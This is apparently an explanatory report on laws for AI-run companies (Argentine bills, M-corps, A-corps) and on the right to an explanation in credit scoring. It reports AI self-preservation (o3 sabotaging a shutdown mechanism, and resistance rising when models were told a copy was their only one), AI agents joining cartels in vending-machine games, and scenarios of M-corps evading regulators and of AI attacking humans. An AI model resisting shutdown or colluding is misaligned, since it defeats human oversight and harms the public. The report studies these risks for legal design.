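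Critics also fear that the bill would make owners and money harder to trace. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint civil-society document aimed mainly at a bill on private property, calls the company law "the vehicle that erases the trail". That description is too harsh for the DAO articles, which require a verified identity behind each token, but it fits chains of ordinary companies better. Article 20 bans hidden members and people who lend their names, but if a company's only member is another company, the bylaws need only identify that company. Pagano's bill would require the name of the human at the end of the chain.

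Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) describes a reform that reduces state intervention in how companies organise themselves. The bill's text supports this, since Article 2 treats rules as optional in cases of doubt and forbids registries to add conditions of their own. But the senate of Corrientes province complained of too much control from Buenos Aires. Its *Resolución Nº 14*, passed on 20 August, asks the province's national senators to revise or remove provisions that impose deadlines and digital procedures on provincial registries and make them send data to a national one. The resolution doesn't mention AI, but the dispute could still delay the articles on automated companies because they are in the same bill.

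Article 14 gives the worry about jobs some basis, since it defines a kind of company by its lack of employees. But it doesn't reward a company for having none, and an ordinary company can already replace its staff with software. El Cronista cites a study by the Argentine Industrial Union and the consultancy Accenture which found that only one in three industrial firms invests in AI. Jobs probably depend more on what the other two-thirds do than on a new legal category of company. Article 18 matters more directly to people who work for a company, because it confirms that members' limited liability covers unpaid wages as well as taxes. Pagano would make the compliance officer responsible for an automated company's labour obligations.

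### Where the two bills stand

The government's bill stalled after the June hearings. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported on 11 August that the governing party had revived it and resumed the committee debate. Specialists gave the committee differing opinions later that month, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The Corrientes resolution of 20 August treats the bill as still pending, and the full Senate appears not to have voted on it by early December. If the Senate passes the bill, the Chamber of Deputies must also vote on it. The law would take effect 180 days after publication.

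Pagano's bill does not seem to have moved beyond filing. Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as written, because Pagano's builds on Law 19.550 and the government's would repeal that law. Deputies who want a responsible human behind every automated company may have a better chance of success if they add that rule to the government's bill.

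## Machine corporations: should companies without a responsible human exist?

Pagano's bill, unlike the government's, would put an identifiable human behind every Argentine company. Scholars have the same disagreement about companies in general. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, want a human in control of every company. Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib, and a philosopher, Simon Goldstein, want the law to create a kind of company that AI agents run and humans only own.

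After Ana hands her lamp company to an AI agent, she still owns it and a register could list her name. That would mostly satisfy Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. Hoel and Aguirre would also ask whether she still controls it.

### A company's rights in the hands of an AI

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes two routes to legal personality. Humans have rights because of what they are, while companies have them for practical reasons. The second idea is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on church law treated a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

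Much of the paper argues that current AI systems don't qualify by the first route, because they probably lack the lasting, unified consciousness on which human rights rest. That argument matters little for companies, since nobody asks whether a company is conscious. The objection to the second route is about its consequences. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026), a summary of the paper, raises the concern that companies have collected many person-like rights over several centuries, and that an AI running a company inherits them all. For example, American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI manager could too.

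Legally, the rights still belong to the company and an owner like Ana can dismiss the manager, but that makes little practical difference if she never intervenes. Hoel also predicts that AIs would use any rights they got to argue for more. Nobody has tested this, but corporate rights have expanded before. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court protected companies' political spending as speech. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* is therefore no longer accurate for American companies when it describes legal personality as a narrow set of rights to own property, make contracts and go to court, well short of free speech.

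### Cheap copies and nobody to imprison

Hoel and Aguirre call an AI-run company with no human in real control a machine corporation, or M-corp. According to Markovic, they think M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery" for two main reasons. Software can copy itself, so one M-corp can quickly become many. And an M-corp has nobody who could go to prison, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution.

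In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in a permissive place such as the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group fights the case in court while moving that company's assets to sister companies. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one actor on a computer network pretends to be many, though here each false identity is a real company with the right to sue.

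Human-run groups already use shell companies in this way, and courts can reverse transfers made to cheat creditors. The M-corp scenario differs mainly in cost. A human group needs staff to manage each company and lawyers to defend it, while AI agents could do most of that work for very little money. Each company would still have to pay a registration fee and usually find a bank willing to open an account, which puts some limit on how many companies a group could run.

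It would also be hard to prove an M-corp's guilt. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and an M-corp's intentions would be somewhere in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Delaware's draft law would ease this problem for its own AI-run companies by presuming that the AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

### What a fine deters, and what prison adds

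Suppose a company can earn $5 million by breaking a rule, with a 30 per cent chance that a regulator catches it and fines it $10 million. The company pays $3 million on average, so breaking the rule still earns it an average of $2 million. If the company has moved its money and the regulator can collect only $1 million, the average payment falls to $0.3 million and the average gain rises to $4.7 million.

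| Invented case | Chance of a fine | Amount collected | Expected fine | Average gain from the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay in full | 30% | $10 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Only $1 million within reach | 30% | $1 million | $0.3 million | $4.7 million |
| The same company, always caught | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Fine doubled, company can pay | 30% | $20 million | $6 million | A loss of $1 million |

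Better policing would barely deter the company with $1 million, which would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught. A larger fine wouldn't deter it either. A company that can pay would profit more from obeying the rule only if the fine exceeded about $16.7 million.

A human manager can also go to prison. Suppose she would receive a $500,000 bonus for the violation but face a 5 per cent chance of two years in prison, and that she wouldn't accept such a sentence for less than $20 million. To her, the risk of prison is equivalent to losing $1 million, twice the bonus, so she refuses. Any chance of prison above 2.5 per cent would stop her. The company loses a profitable opportunity because the person making the decision has a separate and stronger reason to obey. That reason remains however little money the regulator can collect, since the company can't serve her sentence or transfer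 it to a subsidiary.

Hoel and Aguirre are right that a machine corporation has an advantage over a human-run competitor, but only where prosecutors charge individual managers instead of settling with the company alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a similar reason for caution about legal personality for AI: an AI has no body to lock up and no feelings that punishment could affect.

### Why bans on AI personhood miss the target

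Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the first in July 2022, and Utah followed in January 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's list includes weather, plants and atmospheric gases. Supporters argued that giving legal personality to anything other than humans would dilute human rights, although both states already recognize companies as legal persons.

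In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) interprets the two laws as a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature, animals and possibly sentient AI, and expects more such laws. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood.

Those laws would probably not affect Ana's company if it were in Idaho. They prevent courts and officials from treating the AI agent as a person, but the agent doesn't need to be one, because the company owns the stock, signs the lease and goes to court. Even if Idaho denied the agent every right, a company with an operating agreement like Bayern's could still act on the agent's instructions.

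A ban might have limited effects. If a company statute says that a manager must be a "person", the ban would make it harder to argue that software qualifies. It would also conflict with a law like Delaware's draft, which counts an AI agent as a person where the act refers to the manager, but a later legislature could resolve that conflict by amending the ban.

Hoel and Aguirre therefore want a rule that a company may be formed or do business in a place only if some identifiable person has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They would support this rule with a national register of AI agents, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm. California's AB 316 already covers part of this by stopping defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it doesn't require anyone to be in control beforehand.

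### Why AI agents are hard to count

The rival proposal starts from a different problem, that of working out who did something when many AI agents were involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case in which someone lets an AI model speed up a slow home internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model, and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because one of the AI agents has used default passwords to enter a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will say who was behind the agent that approved the connection.

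Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human who sent the AI, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AI systems into groups that pursue the same goals, so that the law can penalize the group that did the harm. The original model and its seventeen copies might count as one thick agent, as eighteen, or as part of a larger agent that includes another company's model. An agent's composition can also change partway through a task, when a developer updates the model or someone gives it new instructions.

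Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, even though it would let the law punish the human behind an AI agent. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, they write, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart. The employer can rarely foresee such a crime, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. Similarly, a careful owner can't watch every decision an AI agent makes, and an owner who tried would lose most of the benefit of having one.

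One thought experiment uses imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why a penalty has to match the offender's goals. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds. Punishing one still deters neither, and Anna will readily confess to protect Betty. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

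A little evidence suggests that the second case can apply to AI. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial attempts. Among models that already resisted shutdown, resistance increased when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Perhaps the threat of shutdown has less effect on these models if another copy would survive. The example of the twins also fits Hoel and Aguirre's scenario quite well. If a thousand sister companies share one goal, dissolving one of them is like punishing Anna.

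### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would have legal personality like any company. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. Delaware's AIC is similar except that its owner can be another company.

An A-corp would act through digital keys. If Ana's company were an A-corp, it would work like this:

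1. Ana registers the A-corp and gives its AI manager a master key, a secret code that lets the manager sign for the company.
2. The manager issues weaker keys to other agents. One can read suppliers' price lists but not buy anything, and another can place orders of up to $2,000.
3. The ordering agent tries to buy 40,000 lamps. The factory's computer checks the key, sees that the order is over the limit, and refuses it.
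4. If an order goes through and causes trouble, an investigator can trace its key back to the master key, the A-corp and Ana.

Nobody has to decide whether today's ordering agent is the same one as yesterday's. Companies already use this technology to control who can read and post in their office chat programs. Under the usual rule, a mistaken order for 40,000 lamps would bind Ana's company. An act would legally count as an A-corp's only if the agent presented a valid key, but the A-corp could not disown a validly signed act by claiming that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority.

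This works better for contracts than for crimes. An agent needs a key to buy lamps, but it doesn't need one to try a default password on a stranger's router, and leaving a signature would make it easier to trace. An investigator might still find the A-corp that paid for the agent's computing power, but an owner who wanted to avoid being found could choose not to use an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and think it may eventually be prudent to require an A-corp for every capable AI agent.

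### Whether the market would favour well-behaved AI

Arbel and colleagues think punishment can work on anything that has goals, whereas *Law at the Speed of AI* assumes that the target must have feelings. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and it can't run at all without computing power. A court that takes an A-corp's assets therefore makes its AI managers less likely to succeed, whether or not they fear anything. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis.

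From this, Arbel and colleagues derive two reasons to expect orderly behaviour. The first is incentives. An AI manager that depends on the company's assets will give powerful keys only to agents that share its goals, and will audit them, because a disloyal agent could spend the money or commit a crime for which the company pays. The second is selection. Companies whose managers choose badly will waste money, lose to competitors and eventually run out of computing power. The survivors will mostly be companies that pursue consistent goals and take care not to lose lawsuits.

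The argument for consistent goals is fairly persuasive, at least for agents with long-term plans. An agent that only has to finish a task by Friday has little reason to protect the company's assets after that. The argument that consistent goals lead to good behaviour is weaker. In the example of the $5 million violation, a well-organised A-corp with plenty of money would still break the rule, because the expected fine is only $3 million. Competition would even favour it over an A-corp that obeyed. The theory predicts lawful behaviour only if penalties are large enough and courts can collect them. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that M-corps would meet these conditions.

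Andon Labs' vending machine games test both positions on a small scale. Claude Opus 5 joined cartels that nobody punished, as the deterrence calculation would predict, but GPT-6 Astra earned more without lying. How developers train their agents seemed to matter a great deal in those games, but neither proposal depends much on it.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein had already gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), where they argued that AI systems themselves should hold rights because this would make humans safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises their proposal as economic rights like those of a corporation.

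The reasoning comes from game theory. In the model, humans and a very capable AI with different goals can each leave the other alone or try to disable it. The payoffs are invented for illustration. If neither side attacks, each gets 3. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is always the better choice, because it yields 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

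Now suppose the AI can own what it earns and enforce its contracts. If both sides keep the peace, they can also trade year after year, which is worth another 4 to each. Peace is now worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Attacking would also be better again if the AI could gain 10 by seizing everything, or if humans had little left to sell it.

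Hoel replies that rights are fundamentally freedom from control, so granting them to AI systems gives up the control that keeps humans safe. His argument seems better for an agent like the one that manages Ana's company, because she can switch it off and doesn't need to bargain with it. Salib and Goldstein's argument becomes relevant only if AI systems are too powerful for humans to rely on controlling them.

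*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a position between the two. Governments create companies and can dissolve the ones they created, so an AI-run company comes with an off-switch. This is a fair answer to the fear that company rights can never be withdrawn. But dissolving a company doesn't stop the software that ran it, and no government can dissolve a company that another country chartered. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the sister companies would also keep operating.

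Some critics think rights for machines would mainly help the businesses that own them. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have rights, and that robot rights would resemble corporate rights and could shield companies from accountability. Arbel and colleagues avoid the first objection because they don't claim AI is conscious or matters morally. The second still applies to the A-corp, since its owners would normally have limited liability.

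### The paid figurehead

Any rule that requires a responsible human gives companies an incentive to hire a figurehead. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Yampolskiy raised the same possibility in 2018, adding that human figureheads could help AI systems obtain further rights.

In the earlier example, the human manager wouldn't accept two years in prison for less than $20 million, but a desperate person hired as a figurehead might accept it for $2 million. At that rate, the figurehead would take a 5 per cent chance of prison for $100,000, which an M-corp that expects to gain $4.7 million from a violation can easily pay. The threat of prison no longer restrains the company, because the person who would go to prison doesn't make its decisions.

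This is why the words "real control" matter so much in Hoel and Aguirre's rule. A figurehead doesn't satisfy it, but somebody has to prove that the person is a figurehead. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) suggests a useful test for a similar case, in which a DAO registers a company to deal with banks. If the company can't control what the DAO's code does, it provides accountability "only in form", so a bank should find out what the company can actually decide. A regulator could likewise check whether a responsible human can see the agent's orders, change its instructions and switch it off, and whether she has ever refused anything it proposed. Someone named as the responsible human for 4,000 companies would be very unlikely to pass.

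The A-corp has a related weakness, since a company could also pay someone to be its registered owner. Hiring a false owner is riskier than hiring a false manager, because the law would treat the company and its profits as the owner's property. But private contracts can reduce that risk, and shell companies have long used hired shareholders. Arbel and colleagues cite the Corporate Transparency Act as a model for disclosing owners, but American companies no longer have to report under it. In *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*, Medina (2026) reports that reforms promised after that leak of offshore records have also fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

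### Foreign companies and empty ones

Hoel and Aguirre's rule would cover foreign companies that operate in a country, as well as those chartered there. They leave open how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. They suggest using banks to enforce the rule. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, could adopt new standards that cut M-corps off from bank accounts.

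Arbel and colleagues answer LoPucki's worry about permissive jurisdictions in much the same way. They would apply the requirement at points that a business can't easily avoid, such as access to American customers and to computing power. A supplier could also refuse to deal with an agent that presented no valid key. Neither plan, nor a ban on doing business, would do much about a company that exists only online, such as a fraud that collects cryptocurrency and runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

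The two sides differ more about companies without money. Under Hoel and Aguirre's rule, the threat of prison might deter the responsible human, but that person might have no savings, so a victim could win in court and still collect almost nothing. An A-corp's owner normally risks only the value of the company. Arbel and colleagues want courts to pierce the veil aggressively if an A-corp has too little capital, mixes its money with its owner's or serves as a cover for fraud. They would also consider unlimited liability if experience shows that owners should pay more.

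Piercing the veil would help victims, but it wouldn't be enough to deter the violation in the example. If courts pierced it half the time, and the owner could then pay the rest of the $10 million fine, the regulator would collect an average of $5.5 million per fine. The expected fine would be $1.65 million. Even if courts always pierced the veil, the expected fine would only return to $3 million, which was already too low.

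Arbel and colleagues don't expect AI managers to split their business among many nearly empty A-corps, because each one costs money to register and fund. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But businesses do create subsidiaries to protect their other assets from a risky activity, and a few dozen could be enough. A minimum capital requirement like Delaware's would make the practice more expensive, and the public record of owners would help a court see which companies belong together.

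### Harm that breaks no law

Suppose the agent running Ana's company learns that it can buy every warehouse near the city and leave half of them empty, so that rival shops have nowhere to store their goods. Assume this is legal, so prison, fines and damages don't apply. An A-corp that responds perfectly to legal incentives would go ahead, because it is designed to make AI agents respond to the law, while legislators decide what the law says.

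Hoel and Aguirre's responsible human could refuse a profitable but harmful plan because she dislikes it or doesn't want to explain it to her neighbours. She might also approve it, as human managers have approved many others, and a court might even tell her that she owes the shareholders their profit. Requiring a human gives the public someone to persuade or shame, but a legislature would have to separately give her a duty to weigh the public's interests against the company's.

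Legislatures can also change the law once they see the harm, but Hoel's point about political spending applies here, because a company that profits from a gap in the law has a reason to pay for campaigns to keep it open. Human-run companies already do this, and an M-corp could too, with no one inside it who has to live under the resulting law.

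## Credit scoring and the right to an explanation

Some laws apply to a company's individual decisions, whether people or algorithms run the company. Some of the oldest cover lending, because lenders were scoring borrowers by formula decades before anyone proposed an AI manager. In both the European Union and the United States, borrowers denied credit because of their score can demand an explanation.

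The European right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them. If the company makes such automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR's preamble mentions automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention, so job applicants have the same right.

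Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of what this means for credit, one on who must give an explanation and the other on what it must include.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and gives banks a score, the estimated probability that the person will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

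Her case reached the CJEU as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan, which was enough to make the score's effect significant.

The court reasoned mainly that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation that nobody could provide. The agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it usually doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

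The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In all three cases, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

This matters for companies without staff. The GDPR already applies to foreign companies that offer loans to people in the EU. If Bruno's automated lender in Argentina did so, it would need a human to review refusals, but only those that borrowers contested. It could hire a contractor, who wouldn't have to control the company, but it couldn't leave the review to another AI agent.

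### What the agency has to explain

In the other case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman with the pseudonym CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

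An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. She then sued the city. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

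In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt the expert's list. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had shown her, it had to explain that as well.

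The CJEU required the agency to give the information it claimed was a trade secret to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

Credit agencies have good reason to keep their scoring methods secret, because a competitor who collected enough explanations could work out the weights. Letting a judge review the disputed information first is a reasonable compromise, but it is slow and expensive. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria, and few people would litigate for so long over €10 a month.

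### What courts and regulators did next

In November 2025, the Wiesbaden court that had referred the SCHUFA case held that SCHUFA must explain the specific factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. LG Bayreuth (2025), a Bavarian regional court, had taken a similar view in April, requiring an agency to explain which data had affected a score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrecy did not excuse the agency from explaining this. It also accepted that people can claim damages if an opaque automated process leaves them feeling powerless.

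Other claimants have lost. In the same month, LG München II (2025), another Bavarian regional court, found that there had been no automated decision and so no duty to explain the score's logic. It added that the agency could rely on its trade secret, which is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's approach unless a judge has examined the secret and weighed it against the claimant's interest. In September 2025 OLG München (2025), Munich's higher regional court, announced that it intended to dismiss an appeal in another scoring case.

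The lack of an automated decision is probably the greater obstacle for borrowers. A score counts as a decision only if a lender relies heavily on it, and applicants rarely know how a bank uses scores. In an appeal to Austria's supreme administrative court, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a company asked whether the right to an explanation requires a specific decision, or whether it is enough that the company might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

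A complaint to a regulator avoids part of this problem, because data protection authorities can demand the information themselves. According to the database Enforcement Tracker, Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in 2023 because the bank didn't adequately explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high income and a good credit history. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 over unexplained credit card refusals.

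In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal is part of a larger package. In its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on the unfinished parts in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

The GDPR right doesn't cover borrowers whose loan officer considers a score but exercises independent judgment. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant to cover them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies to significant decisions that a company takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final decision. The company must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the act, which lists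 high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, concludes that the GDPR takes priority where both could apply. BEUC wants official guidelines that tell companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse.

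The start date of Article 86 has become confusing. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to postpone the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For uses in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

Borrowers have formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. A borrower could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The lender's argument seems stronger, because Article 86 requires a system to be both high-risk and listed in Annex III.

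The amended Article 111 applies the AI Act to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installed a credit model in November 2027 and left it unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. A scorecard written by hand probably falls outside the act altogether, since the preamble excludes software that only follows rules set by humans. The GDPR would still protect borrowers in both groups, but only for fully automated decisions.

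### American adverse action notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to send an adverse action notice, whether or not a human took part in the decision. The notice is usually due within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and it must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the "principal" reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score.

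The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons for an adverse credit decision is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets lenders keep the reasons very short. A notice can list "length of residence" without explaining whether the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time, or how much longer would have been enough. If the lender used a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

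The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars about how these duties apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against choosing the closest phrase from the regulator's sample form when it wasn't the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

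The act, Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, so lenders must still give specific reasons. Neither the act nor the regulation has an exception for complicated models, and a court could reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular without relying on it. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) counted 67 documents that the Bureau withdrew that day and explained how lawyers can still use them in court. But the withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders from the regulator that would have enforced the requirement.

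An AI-run company in Delaware's proposed sandbox would also have to give these notices if it lent money, because the state committee could not waive federal law.

### A scorecard worked by hand

Carla, a hypothetical applicant, earns €3,000 a month and spends half of it on debt repayments. She has missed a payment in the past but has a steady job. The lender uses a scorecard that starts everyone at 650 points, and it approves anyone who ends with at least 620. Carla loses 40 points for her debt ratio and 25 for the missed payment, and gains 10 for the job, so she ends with 595 and the lender refuses her.

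Lenders usually give reasons as reason codes, which are short standard phrases for the factors that hurt the applicant most. If the lender ranks the factors by points lost, Carla's codes are "debt ratio" and then "late payment". Her job can't be a reason because it raised her score.

The commentary on Regulation B also allows a different method, which compares her with people who only just passed. The averages in this table are invented too.

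| Factor | Carla | Average applicant who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Late payment | −25 | −5 | −20 |
| Steady job | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| Total | 595 | 620 | −25 |

Now the late payment comes first, because many people who pass also have a lot of debt but few have missed a payment. Both rankings are correct, and the commentary doesn't require lenders to use either. Carla gets the same two reasons in a different order, but on a scorecard with twenty factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of method could determine which ones she sees.

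Unlike the two lists, a counterfactual explanation shows her how to get approved, because it states what would have had to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 to explain a decision without disclosing the model, and the CJEU suggested something similar in CK's case.

Carla is 25 points short of the 620 she needs. Without the late payment she would have exactly 620, and without the whole debt penalty she would have 635. If each penalty applies either in full or not at all, the late payment is therefore the smallest change that would let her pass. But it is also the one thing she can't change, except by waiting until the lender stops counting it.

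Debt is easier to change. Suppose the lender deducts two points for every percentage point of the debt ratio above 30 per cent, so Carla loses 40 points at a ratio of 50 per cent. She can lose at most 15, so the ratio must fall to 37.5 per cent. On her present income, she would have to cut her repayments from €1,500 to €1,125 a month. A lender that wants to tell people the "smallest" change must decide how to compare a missed payment with a €375 cut in monthly repayments, and which changes it can reasonably ask of them.

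The lender could also truthfully tell Carla that she would have passed with an income of €4,000. But if she changes jobs to earn that much, she may lose the 10 points for steady employment, leaving her with 610. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) warn about advice that ignores how changing one fact can change another. To pass in a new job, Carla would need to earn about €4,615. Even then, she might not pass, because neither European nor American law requires the lender to keep the same scorecard until she reapplies.

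### Two methods, two answers

A scorecard is easy to explain because each factor adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on others, and lenders often explain these models with Shapley values. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among its members. In credit, it starts with a comparison applicant, called the baseline, and replaces the baseline's factors with the real applicant's one at a time. A factor's Shapley value is the change in the result when that factor is replaced, averaged over every possible order of replacement. The order makes no difference for Carla's scorecard, so her Shapley values are the numbers in the last column of the table.

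A hypothetical lender approves anyone who has a guarantor (feature A) or a home to offer as security (feature B). Diego has neither, so the lender refuses him. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the baseline applicant has both features.

1. Remove the guarantor first. The result is still 1, because the home is enough. Removing the home then reduces it to 0, so the home gets −1 and the guarantor gets 0.
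2. Remove the home first. By the same reasoning, the guarantor gets −1 and the home gets 0.
3. Average the two orders. Each feature gets −½, and together they account for the whole drop from 1 to 0.

If an explanation attributes half of the result to each problem, Diego could easily conclude that he must fix both. A counterfactual explanation would show him that either a guarantor or a home would be enough.

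The Shapley values would be the same if the lender required both. Whichever feature goes first would then cause the refusal and get −1, so each feature again averages −½.

| Lender's rule | Shapley value of guarantor | Shapley value of home | What Diego needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | −½ | −½ | One of them |
| Both are necessary | −½ | −½ | Both |

The choice of baseline also changes how the blame is divided, even when Diego and the lender's rule stay the same. If either a guarantor or a home is enough, comparing Diego with an applicant who has a guarantor but no home would put all the blame on his lack of a guarantor and none on his lack of a home.

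Neither method is wrong. Shapley values divide up the difference between Diego and someone else, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would be enough. But a counterfactual can also omit useful information. If the lender tells Diego only that he would have passed with a guarantor, he doesn't learn that owning a home would also have been enough, or that the lender considered his housing at all. For someone who wants to contest a refusal, a list of the data the lender used may be more useful than advice. Giving Diego both would come closer to what the CJEU described.

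### Whether explanations are accurate, and whether they help

Carla's reason codes come directly from the scorecard used to refuse her. When lenders use a complex model, they often need a separate program to estimate which features mattered from the model's inputs and outputs, and that estimate can be wrong.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest lender could deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP are two popular programs for explaining a model's decisions, and SHAP does so by estimating Shapley values. Both feed the model many artificial variations of an applicant, which a model can be built to recognise. In one test, on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the model judged real applicants by gender alone but used a harmless feature for cases it identified as artificial. The explanations could then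 cite the harmless feature and hide the discrimination. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

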